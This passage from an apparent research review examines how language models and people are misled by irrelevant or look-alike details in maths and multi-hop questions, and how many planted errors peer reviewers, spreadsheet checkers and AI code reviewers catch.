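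The right remedy may also depend on whether the worker has the relevant knowledge. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "semantic illusion" only for errors that disappear when someone rewords the question. The paper did not study false premises in particular, but it found that existing remedies corrected these errors far more often than errors that survived every rewording. A request to check should likewise help most when the worker already knows about Noah or can see both halves of a contradiction. The colleague who has to price three extra coaches can check the premise by multiplying 6 by 53 if he has the hire firm's list and the number of pupils. If he has neither, asking him to check may only make him doubt the premise, whether or not it is true.

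## Irrelevant and misleading details in maths and multi-hop questions

An organiser who receives ten notes about a trip has to decide which of them to use. Sending her the original documents as well gives her a chance to catch a wrong figure, but also gives her more figures that have nothing to do with her question. Researchers call such material a distractor. Take this problem: "A school hires 6 coaches with 53 seats each for 312 pupils. How many seats stay free?" The answer is 6. Someone could add at least three kinds of distractor:

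- An irrelevant sentence, such as "The driver has worked for the hire firm for 8 years." It contains a number but gives no reason to calculate with it.
- An irrelevant number that invites an operation, as in "Four of the seats are slightly narrower than the rest." A careless reader subtracts 4 and answers 2.
- A plausible but wrong fact, such as "The coaches have 51 seats", in a note about a different hire firm. A reader who uses it gets 306 seats and leaves 6 pupils without one.

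A reader can tell from the question itself that the driver and the narrow seats don't matter, but to reject 51, they have to keep track of which firm each note describes.

### One added sentence

An early test used models that are now several generations old. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. They added one sentence to each, just before the question. By filling in templates, they produced 58,052 variants that differed in three respects:

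- The sentence was about the problem's topic or about something else, such as a shoe size.
- It mentioned somebody connected with a character ("Jeanne's neighbor") or a stranger ("Ada").
- Its number was of a similar size to those in the problem or of a very different size.

With an ordinary chain of thought, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original maths problems, but only 72% of a sample of 4,000 variants with an irrelevant sentence added. Sentences that resembled the rest of the problem distracted the model most. It solved 63% of the variants when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 81% when it was not. Accuracy also fell from 77% to 68% when the sentence mentioned someone linked to a character in the problem. The size of the number in the sentence mattered less.

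The paper also reports that the model solved every variant of only 6% of the problems. That figure looks worse than it is, because the sample had about 40 variants per problem. Even a model that got each variant right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would solve every variant of only 13% of the problems.

Shi and colleagues also tested least-to-most prompting, in which the model lists subquestions and answers them in order. It held up slightly better, with accuracy falling from 94% to 77.5%. But a distractor can get into the subquestions. In one problem, Maria's soap costs $8 a bar, each bar lasts two months, and her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. The question was how much Maria spends on soap in a year. The model's first subquestion was how much she spends on soap every 10 months. It then wrote that she buys a new bar every 10 months, and answered $960 instead of $48.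 Another worker given only that subquestion would have seen the neighbour's schedule presented as Maria's.

Adding the sentence "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" raised accuracy with a chain of thought from 72.4% to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. Showing the model a solved example that contained an irrelevant sentence helped about as much. Taking the most common of 20 answers raised accuracy more, to 88.1%.

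Telling a model to ignore irrelevant details could also make it ignore details it needs. Shi and colleagues found little sign of this on ordinary GSM8K problems. With the instruction, accuracy went from 60.3% to 58.8% with a chain of thought, and from 59.8% to 60.3% with least-to-most prompting.

### Five small kiwis

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested models on maths problems containing an irrelevant statement that seems to call for a calculation. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and the much smaller Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Every model tested did worse on these problems, which the researchers call GSM-NoOp. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65%, and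 that of o1-preview, one of the stronger models at the time, also fell significantly.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that models match a problem to similar ones from their training instead of reasoning formally. Many training problems that mention smaller fruit may require subtraction, so the models subtracted. They also often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context.

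Another explanation is that the models read the problem the way school problems are usually meant. School problems seldom contain surplus numbers, so a reader who assumes that every number has a purpose will look for a use for the five kiwis. The word "but" encourages this. In *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write distractors under rules that prohibited "but", "however" and "though".

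Their rejected drafts also show how easily an added detail becomes relevant. In one, Betty is saving for a wallet and still needs $5. The draft adds that her grandparents gave her another $2 for good grades, which changes the answer to $3. A benchmark that kept the original solution would have marked $3 as wrong.

The mistake in the kiwi problem is harder to excuse, because the question asks how many kiwis Oliver has, and small ones still count. Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed models eight solved problems in which the correct solution ignored a statement of this kind. These examples should have made it clear that some numbers were unnecessary, yet Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. This result counts against the charitable explanation for these two small models.

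In another test, the models saw eight solved versions of the same question without the added statement. Several still did not recover their accuracy, though some that were weaker on ordinary problems improved a great deal. This test is less informative, because a reader who has seen eight versions that don't mention small kiwis has more reason to think they matter when the ninth does.

Even if the models misjudged what was relevant, that does not mean they cannot reason. o1-mini correctly doubled 44 and added up the three days, and its only mistake was the subtraction. People make similar mistakes. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies from 1979 to 2002 in which irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of some children and even adults. Those studies predate the models and the benchmarks, so they cannot show whether a typical ten-year-old would do better than o1-mini on the kiwi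 problem.

### Choosing the quantities and doing the sums

The GSM-DC benchmark removes doubt about what the writer of a problem meant. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a program build each of its problems as a graph. The nodes are quantities, and arrows lead from each quantity to those that depend on it.

In one example, a campus has 3 supermarkets, a science park has one more market than the campus has supermarkets, and the campus has four times as many meat markets as the park has markets. The question asks for the number of meat markets. The program then adds a distractor, the number of seafood supermarkets, which equals the sum of the other three quantities. Distractors can depend on quantities in the solution, but never the reverse, so they cannot affect the answer.

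The program marks each solution in two ways. Path accuracy requires the solution to use every quantity it needs and no others. Step accuracy also requires every calculation to be right. On five-step problems, raising the number of distractors from 1 to 15 cut step accuracy from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1.

Final answers remained right more often than this, which the researchers attribute to the solution format that the models learned from examples in the prompt. Lucky guesses may also have contributed. GSM-DC uses arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so a guess is right about one time in five.

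The researchers also describe how the error rate *E* grows with the number of distractors *m*:

*E* ∝ *m*^δ.

For Grok-3-Beta, they give an exponent δ of about 0.11 on problems with two steps and 0.49 on problems with five, and conclude that distractors do more harm in longer problems. The larger exponent does not fit their results. Grok's error rate was 57% with one distractor, and a δ of 0.49 would put it above 100% with four. The measured rise to 81% with fifteen distractors corresponds to a δ of about 0.13.

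To separate the choice of quantities from the arithmetic, the researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on different sets of problems. They then tested it on problems of up to 15 steps that contained distractors.

| Training problems | Right quantities | Right quantities and right sums |
|---|---|---|
| Without distractors | 41.3% | 35.9% |
| With and without | 71.2% | 70.0% |
| With distractors | 74.7% | 73.2% |

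Most of the failures came from choosing the wrong quantities. But even when the model trained without distractors chose the right ones, it made arithmetic errors in 13% of solutions, compared with 2% for the model trained with distractors. Yang, Huang and colleagues conclude that distractors also disrupt arithmetic. This conclusion is less certain, because the model trained without distractors also failed on 18% of problems that had no distractors, and arithmetic errors may account for many of those failures.

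Training on problems with many distractors worked best. It raised step accuracy on problems with distractors from 36% to 78%, and accuracy on problems without them stayed at 82%. So the model did not get worse at using relevant information, unlike GPT-OSS-20B, which got worse at using correct drafts after it was trained to start over from wrong ones. But the model solved only 19% of the problems with distractors that were longer than any in the training set.

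### How much of the effect remains in school maths

More recent models handle irrelevant sentences much better. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) tests small open models on maths problems with up to 50 distractors.

| Model | 1 distractor | 10 distractors | 50 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 74.5% | 65.0% | 44.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 89.0% | 89.5% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.5% | 93.0% | 80.0% |
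| Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 96.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 92.5% | 95.5% | 91.0% |

Ten distractors made little difference to any model except Llama, the oldest. Even 50 distractors lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by only 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Still, average accuracy was lower with distractors that resembled the problem (80%) than with others (88%).

Stronger models seem to have even less trouble. As mentioned earlier, irrelevant remarks in a partial solution did not lower the accuracy of GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 on school problems. The large drops in accuracy found in 2023 and 2024 are therefore weak evidence of how current frontier models handle simple maths in English.

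Small models remain easier to distract in languages with less training text. On a Bengali test in *DAGGER* (2026), distractors lowered the accuracy of the reasoning model Qwen3-8B by 14 to 20 points, although it wrote about five times as much per problem as models without reasoning training. Across the models tested, the worst distractors were quantities belonging to a person or thing related to the one in the question, such as how much shampoo Maria's neighbour buys.

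### Losing count in a long task

A worker may have more trouble with distractors when it has to carry a value through many steps. In October 2026, Serval's *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* gave Qwen3-8B 400 short records one at a time, with thinking turned off. For each record, the model had to state how many it had processed, copy a code in capital letters and add two numbers. If it had already seen the code, it had to report a duplicate instead.

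In 20 runs without distractors, the model never lost count in 8,000 steps. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs. A repeat on a second computer gave the same result. On one of the two machines, 5,072 of the 8,000 counts were wrong, while errors in the codes and sums stayed below 1% and did not measurably change. Each sum depends only on the current record, but the model keeps count mostly by relying on the last number it wrote.

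Serval confirmed this in runs without the irrelevant text by adding 10 to one of the counts in the model's history. The model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When a reminder of the right count preceded each new record, the model returned to the right number within two steps every time.

The reminder also worked against the irrelevant text. Over 200 steps, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder, in 19 of 20 with neutral text of the same length, and in none with the reminder. A single reminder after the first mistake was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that needed one, only 4 returned to the right count with enough steps left to judge the recovery and kept it to the end. An ordinary program can supply the reminder for a count, but for most intermediate results nobody has a trusted copy of the right answer.

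Useful text can also make a model lose count. When Serval listed the codes that the model had already seen, the list helped the model recognise duplicates but made it lose count in all 20 runs, typically by step 18, compared with step 114 for the irrelevant block. A developer who adds material to help with one part of a worker's task should therefore check the other parts too.

### Passages that lead to the wrong answer

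A multi-hop question requires several facts, some of which depend on others. *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) describes bridge questions, in which the reader needs a name from one article to find the next. A mistake about that name, called a subanswer, leads the reader to the wrong article. A standard version of the test provides ten paragraphs, some of which cover related subjects but do not support the answer.

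*BridgeRAG* (2026) gives an example in which the question mentions *The Terminator* but answering it requires a passage about Maria Shriver, who is linked to the film through Arnold Schwarzenegger. A model that compared each passage only with the question ranked one about the film higher. It selected the right passage when it was also given the one about Schwarzenegger. A worker searching for documents may thus need the previous subanswer to recognise the right one, and a wrong subanswer will misdirect the search.

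Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, built passages that support wrong chains of this kind. One question they discuss is who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. A model could answer this from memory, so they used a model to replace the facts in each chain with invented ones and rewrite the passages to match.

They then added one distractor chain for each step of the question, starting at that step. For the *UHF* question, one chain might name the company that promoted the film, then that company's founder. Another might name the right company, then its lawyer instead of its founder. Each wrong answer is the same type as the correct one, such as a person or a place, so a model cannot succeed by picking the only person in the text.

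Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exactly the expected answer to 59.1% of the original questions when it received only the passages it needed. With invented facts, the figure fell to 50.9%. The paper gives two figures for the full test with distractors, 47.7% and 44.3%. The lower one is more likely to be right, because the model scored no more than 45.1% on questions of any length. If so, the distractors lowered its score by another 6 to 7 points, somewhat less than the invented facts did. For Qwen2.5-7B, the invented facts lowered the score by 10 points and the distractors by another 5.

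Longer questions were harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.5% on two-step questions and 31.1% on four-step questions. But four-step questions also have four distractor chains instead of two, so the drop could come from the extra steps, the extra distractors, or both.

### Random text and look-alikes

Some distractors are much more damaging than others. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested models with random documents and with misleading material that another model had written to fit each question. The table shows results for MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, and for a 2025 mathematics competition.

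| Model | MuSiQue, no distractor | Random document | Look-alike | Competition maths, no distractor → look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 85% | 37% | 88% → 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 74% | 46% | 73% → 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 80% | 69% | 67% | 76% → 41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 74% | 64% | 93% → 90% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored best on MuSiQue without distractors and worst with look-alike distractors, though a random document hardly affected its score. DeepSeek-R1 withstood the look-alikes on MuSiQue but lost nearly half its score in mathematics. A model's accuracy on clean questions therefore poorly predicts how well it will choose among passages.

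Some wrong answers here may not be failures of judgment. Lee and colleagues removed distractors that helped to solve the problem, but that check could have let through a passage that flatly contradicted the evidence. A reader faced with such a passage could only point out the conflict or guess, as with contradictory premises.

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, also depends on the choice of average. It comes from an 8-billion-parameter model tested on eleven sets of tasks. The researchers combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest one, and this model scored only 0.8% on one set with look-alikes present. With an ordinary average, its score falls by about 45%.

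Irrelevant text can also distract GPT-5 when it is unsure of the facts. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) asks models when companies were founded, first without context and then with irrelevant text. In a group of questions that GPT-5 got right about 58% of the time without context, half of its correct answers (±17 percentage points) became wrong when the irrelevant text was added. But at that accuracy GPT-5 is partly guessing, so some of those answers might have changed if the researchers had asked again without the irrelevant text.

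These models all date from 2025, so the results do not show how well the best models of late 2026 resist look-alike passages. The improvement on school maths is weak evidence that newer models resist them, because rejecting a misleading passage requires more than ignoring an irrelevant detail in a maths problem.

Lee and colleagues used a prompt designed to help a model find relevant documents in a large collection. It rarely helped across the eleven sets of tasks, but on MuSiQue with look-alikes it raised the accuracy of three open models by 4.5 to 6 points. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on those questions by about 4 to 5 points in two of the models and by 26 points in the weakest, which had started at 8%. Rewarding the models for picking out the helpful information before answering gave the best average across all the tasks, but on the MuSiQue questions it did better than rewarding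 right answers alone in only one of the three models.

Lee and colleagues found that letting models use document search and a calculator raised their accuracy on problems without distractors but lowered it on problems with them. The models treated misleading text as evidence and carried the resulting guesses into later steps. Sometimes they also searched again based on what they had wrongly accepted, which brought in more irrelevant text.

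## How many planted errors people find

Most of the workers described so far had another job to do, such as answering a question or adding up numbers. Peer reviewers, auditors and code inspectors check finished work for errors, and researchers have tested them with planted errors for decades. The share they find is a rough upper limit on the share that an organiser would find when she only wants to know whether the pupils will fit. People who faced the Moses illusion also did better when they only had to look for distortions.

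The test material also makes checking easier in one respect, because it contains far more errors than ordinary work does. Bottoms and colleagues found that people catch more errors when errors are common.

### Peer review

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues tested 607 people who reviewed for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Using a method they had described in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), they took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. The reviewers received the reports one at a time, some months apart.

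On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Baxt and colleagues got a similar result in 1998, when they sent a flawed paper to 262 reviewers for an emergency-medicine journal. The 203 who returned a review missed two thirds of the major errors. *The Peer Review Process* describes another test from that year, in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and no reviewer found more than five.

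The BMJ reviewers knew the papers were part of a study but received only the journal's usual guidance. Some looked the papers up and found that they were based on published articles. A few of these concluded that the papers must be good, while others realised that somebody had corrupted them and searched harder for errors.

Reviewers also differed a good deal in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 around the average of 2.58. If all the reviewers had been equally good, and finding one error had not affected the chance of finding another, the standard deviation would have been at most 1.4. An editor who relies on a single reviewer therefore risks getting one who finds fewer errors than most.

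A reviewer with a low score may have noticed more errors than they reported. As Schroter and colleagues acknowledge, a reviewer's main task is to advise the editor, and someone who has found three fatal flaws may see no point in listing six more. But this cannot explain the results of reviewers who did not reject the paper, because they reported fewer errors than those who did. The most commonly reported error was a biased method of randomisation, mentioned by over 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper and under 40% of those who did not.

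Training helped reviewers find only slightly more errors. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop and another received exercises to do at home. On the second paper, the workshop group found 2.96 major errors on average and the home group 3.14, while untrained reviewers found 2.13. By the third paper, about six months later, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Of the workshop participants who were asked, 81% had expected their reviews to improve.

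### Spelling mistakes, spreadsheets and programs

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) collects detection rates for proofreading, spreadsheets and computer programs. *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold-Nöteberg, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) summarises earlier research on how well auditors review working papers, the documents that record the work behind an audit. Whether auditors report the errors they find is a separate question.

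| Material checked | Share of errors that one person finds |
|---|---|
| Text with simple spelling mistakes | 81% |
| Text with more complex spelling mistakes | 66% |
| Spreadsheets (nine experiments, over 1,000 people) | 60% on average |
| Audit working papers | rarely above 50% |
| Medical papers, major errors (the BMJ test) | 29% to 33% |
| Computer programs | 20% to 40% |

The rates depend on which errors the researchers planted or looked for, so the table does not show that programmers are worse checkers than proofreaders. Rates can vary more within one experiment than between fields. Panko cites a 2004 test in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. None found all 14, fewer than 10% found each of the three hardest, and under 60% found even the simplest.

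People make mistakes at a much lower rate than they miss them. In 14 laboratory studies of people building spreadsheets alone, 3.9% of cells contained an error. But even a low error rate makes at least one error likely across many cells, and checking at the usual rates often leaves at least one. If a result depends on 100 cells, each with an independent 3.9% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 98%. If a checker finds and corrects 60% of the errors, the chance that at least one remains is 79%. If the checker corrects 83%, that chance falls to 49%.

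### Errors that look right

How hard an error is to find depends partly on how much the checker must know to see it. A misspelt word looks wrong on the page, although people are less likely to notice it when the word is longer or the material is more complex. A formula that adds up the wrong column looks like any other formula, so the checker has to know what it was supposed to calculate. The BMJ reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of a study.

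Auditors distinguish mechanical errors, such as a wrong sum, from conceptual ones, such as an unsuitable method. Ramsay found in 1994 that senior auditors were better at catching mechanical errors, while the managers above them were better at catching conceptual ones. An organisation that replaces one kind of reviewer with the other may catch more errors of one type but miss more of the other.

Experience with spreadsheets does not seem to be enough to make people better at finding errors in them. Panko cites a 1993 study in which people with more spreadsheet experience inspected a spreadsheet faster but found no more errors. This fits the results on the Moses illusion, where knowing the subject did help, because experienced spreadsheet users may still not know the facts they need to spot an error, such as how many seats a coach has.

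Omissions are especially hard to detect. Panko describes an experiment in which participants calculated the cost of building a wall. The instructions said that crews of two would work three eight-hour days, which makes 48 hours of labour. Many participants left out one of these numbers. Someone who forgets that each crew has two members calculates 3 × 8 = 24, and a checker who looks only at the spreadsheet sees a correct multiplication. To find the error, the checker has to work out from the instructions what the formula should contain, which means redoing much of the original task.

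The school trip could fail in the same way. Suppose eight teachers decide to travel by coach after all, but nobody adds them to the list. Then 320 people need seats, and the six coaches have only 318. Every figure in the file would still pass a check, because there are 312 pupils, each coach has 53 seats, and 6 × 53 is 318.

Peer reviewers are also bad at noticing missing information. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. Nobody had planted these deficiencies, and reviewers may have thought some of them too minor to mention. Ought's judges also often failed to notice that key evidence was missing.

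People can evidently miss even contradictions, which should be easier to find because both statements are on the page. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) define a discrepancy as two or more statements or results that cannot both be true. They chose a published article with many discrepancies and asked 260 readers, from medical students to professors, to examine its tables and figures. Together, the readers found 39 discrepancies, all of which had been in the article when it was published. People may read the two conflicting statements pages apart and never compare them.

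### What a second checker adds

In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists independently searched 100 trial reports for discrepancies, typically spending about 23 minutes on each report. A senior scientist then looked for more. A discrepancy counted only if all four agreed that the report didn't explain it.

| Who found the discrepancy | Number | Share |
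|---|---|---|
| One of the three scientists | 299 | 62% |
| Two of them | 78 | 16% |
| All three | 69 | 14% |
| Only the senior scientist | 33 | 7% |

From these counts, each of the three found 46% of the known discrepancies on average, even though the scientists were looking specifically for contradictions. The true rate must be lower if all four missed some discrepancies. Most of the discrepancies were each found by only one scientist, so a second reader was clearly worth having.

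Discussion between checkers may add little to what they find separately. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, under conditions meant to prevent rushing, the students found 63% of the errors. They then inspected the spreadsheet again in 20 groups of three and found 83%. But no group found an error that all its members had missed alone, and one group lost an error that a member had found, so merging the members' individual lists would have done at least as well.

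The gain from pooling was also smaller than it would have been if students found errors independently of each other. In that case, three students who each had a 63% chance of finding any given error would together find 95% of them. The groups found fewer because some errors were hard for everyone, so members tended to miss the same ones. Pooling still helped most with the kinds of error that were hard to detect, probably because most individuals found the easy ones on their own.

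The same calculation applies to journal reviewers. The average BMJ reviewer found 29% of the major errors in the first paper, so two reviewers together would find about 49% if their misses were independent, and fewer if some errors were hard for both to spot.

### People checking a model's reasoning

A model's chain of thought is much shorter than a medical paper, and people can check it much more reliably. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (September 2026), Lim, Shin and Hong asked 50 participants from university classes to check solutions by the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The problems involved school maths, logic or facts from several passages, and the solutions averaged about four steps.

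GPT-5 wrote a solution to each problem in six formats. The researchers kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six, then planted a single error in some of the solutions. The error was either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. For each solution, participants chose the step with the error, or answered that there was no error or that they could not tell.

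| Format of the solution | Errors located | False alarms | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Chain of thought | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Chain chosen by majority vote among five | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Subquestions answered in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

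Participants were best at locating errors in the ordinary chain of thought and located far fewer in the format that began with a plan, but more of them preferred the plan format than any other. Their preferences were therefore a poor guide to how well they could check a format. They also most often chose subquestions as the best format for locating errors, although it produced the most false alarms, where they objected to about one sound solution in five.

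This result matters for divided work because an overseer of a divided task would see a list of subquestions and subanswers. But the evidence that subquestions are worse than an ordinary chain is weak. Each participant judged only one solution in each format, and some of these were correct, so every percentage comes from a few dozen judgments at most. A single extra mistake could account for most of the gap between 95.5% and 90.5%. The rates also do not all cover the same kinds of problem, because in the test on factual questions only the subquestion and template formats had planted errors.

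The high rates probably overstate how well people would do outside the experiment. Lim and colleagues showed each participant the same problem in all six formats, so a sound solution could reveal the mistake in an altered one. An organiser who receives a single chain of thought has no second version to compare it with. Each altered solution also contained only one error, which participants could find from the text alone. The experiment therefore didn't test whether people would notice an error like the wrong figure of 51 seats without seeing the hire firm's list.

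### Experts who start from an AI's review

If people miss many errors alone, a model could search first and give them a list of what it found. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, who had a median of ten years' programming experience. The researchers planted problems in small Java and Python programs, such as a stopwatch and a game of noughts and crosses. These included logic bugs, duplicated code and documentation that did not match the program. The developers completed 72 reviews, divided equally between three conditions:

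- In the manual condition, they reviewed the program without help.
- In the second condition, they started from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, extend or discard.
- In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written it and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers that it was automatically generated.

Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Those who started from GPT-4's review also found 50%, although that review already contained 42% of the problems on average. When given a complete list of the problems, developers usually reported all of them.

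Reviews done with GPT-4's help listed an average of 11.8 problems of any kind, compared with 7.7 in the manual reviews, but the additional problems were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted problems an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's other findings 1.6. GPT-4 missed some serious bugs, including one in a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

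Tufano and colleagues suggest that developers concentrated on the places GPT-4 had pointed out and searched less elsewhere. Developers commented on 484 different lines of code in total when reviewing manually, compared with 371 when starting from GPT-4's review. If they had kept GPT-4's correct findings and still caught half of the problems it missed, they would have found about 71% of all the problems.

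Another explanation is that GPT-4 found mostly problems that developers would have found anyway. Its review would then add little even if they searched as carefully as before, just as Panko's students added less to each other's lists than independent checkers would have. The lines the developers commented on support the first explanation, but both could be true. The study is also too small to rule out a useful benefit or some harm. Its estimate is that GPT-4's review could have changed the detection rate from 50% to anything between about 33% and 66%.

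The complete list saved no time either, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. This is some evidence that they did not simply accept the list. But all of its comments on the planted problems were correct, so the experiment does not show how often developers would have rejected a wrong one. Developers in the GPT-4 condition kept 89% of the problems it reported. The researchers suggest showing the automated review only after developers have submitted their own, to keep the two searches separate.

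### AI code reviewers in late 2026

Models now review code far better than GPT-4 did in that experiment. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI agents on 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each containing a real bug that a person had later confirmed and fixed. The agents did not know there was a bug, and they succeeded if the bug was among the five findings they ranked as most serious.

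Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before accepting the change, and 64.2% of those that people had missed in the original review and found only afterwards. The score does not count false alarms, so an agent could report four nonexistent bugs alongside a real one without lowering its score.

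Like people, the agents had more trouble when the evidence was somewhere else, as with bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of a program. Their performance fell by as much as 25.5% on code from a large company, where a reviewer more often needed to know about the rest of the project. Yang and colleagues also found cases in which agents trusted an upstream worker's misleading code comment or description of the change, even though they were supposed to be checking that worker's code.

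Some wrong code is harder to catch because it has already passed a test. For *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (November 2026), Shen, Zhang and Wang collected 90 patches, or proposed changes, that AI agents had written for the web framework Django. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but after using stricter tests and rechecking every label, the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude models then reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. The models could read the code and write and run their own tests.

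| Reviewer | Wrong patches stopped: low effort | Medium | High | Correct patches stopped at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% | 53% | 55% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 40% | 51% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 36% | 49% | 11% |

Even the best setting let through 45% of the wrong patches. How much review improves the code a team accepts depends on how many patches are wrong before review. If one in six is wrong, 83% are correct without review, and 91% of those that Opus accepts at high effort are correct. A high-effort review by Opus cost about 12 cents, so it may be worth paying for even though it misses many wrong patches.

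These figures may understate how well the models did. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the task description may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so accepting them could be reasonable. Claude Opus 5.5, itself one of the three reviewers, made this judgment, and no person has confirmed it. When Shen and colleagues left those patches out, only 23 wrong ones remained, and high effort no longer had a clear advantage over low for any of the models.

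Opus often remembered the official correction from its training, but this did not reliably help either. In reviews where this memory seemed decisive, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in the others. Harder patches might account for the difference, but a reviewer who remembers the solution could also see that a patch resembles it and overlook the differences. For much the same reason, people who know that Noah built the ark miss the error when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on it.

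## When workers check upstream work and report problems

Peer reviewers and code inspectors look for errors because they are asked to. An organiser who only has to multiply two numbers decides for herself whether to look up the number of seats and, if she finds a mistake, whether to tell anyone.

### Paying to see the original

Breitmoser, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Organizational Design and Error Propagation*, designed a task in which people could check only by paying. At Wuhan University, 252 people worked in groups of nine. The first person in a chain saw a string of 12 characters, such as 3nd8e%f2cdr$, and had 20 seconds to copy it. The second person copied the first person's version, and so on up to the ninth. Everyone did this 36 times, four times in each position.

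As with the figure of 51 seats, people could spot a wrong message only by comparing it with the original. In every original, the sixth and twelfth characters were symbols and the rest were letters or numbers. If a wrong copy broke this pattern, the computer rearranged it to fit before showing it to the next person.

At the end, the computer drew one task at random for each person and paid them 50 yuan (about $7) if that task had succeeded. In half of the groups, a task succeeded if the person's own copy matched the original, so errors from upstream still cost them money. In the other half, only the ninth copy counted, and all nine people won or lost together. Half of the groups under each rule could buy a look at the original, for 3 yuan in two rounds and 15 yuan in the other two.

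| What the pay depended on | Original for sale? | Message on screen copied correctly | Ninth copy matched the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chain's result | no | 94.0% | 60.7% |
| Own copy | no | 96.0% | 68.3% |
| The chain's result | yes | 95.7% | 85.7% |
| Own copy | yes | 96.6% | 88.5% |

People copied about equally well in all four arrangements, but small differences in accuracy compound over nine steps. If each worker is right 94% of the time, the whole chain is right 57% of the time, and at 96% this rises to 69%. The measured results are close to these figures. At the ninth position, being able to buy the original had a large and clear effect, but the effect of the pay rule was not statistically significant.

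Buying a few looks at the original kept most final copies right, because one look can undo every earlier mistake. Groups whose pay depended on their own copies bought an average of 1.6 looks per chain. When a look cost 3 yuan, they bought one in 21.7% of tasks, and 92.1% of the final copies were right. At 15 yuan, they bought one in 12.8% of tasks, and 84.9% of the final copies were right. Groups paid for the chain's result bought a look in 18.5% of tasks at 3 yuan and 10.3% at 15 yuan.

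### When people bought it

Before copying, each participant estimated the chance that the message on the screen was right, and could earn extra money for a good estimate.

| Position | Chain's result: bought the original | Chain's result: average estimate | Own copy: bought the original | Own copy: average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 93% | 10% | 94% |
| 4 | 11% | 85% | 17% | 88% |
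| 6 | 15% | 81% | 21% | 83% |
| 8 | 19% | 76% | 21% | 81% |
| 9 | 39% | 75% | 33% | 78% |

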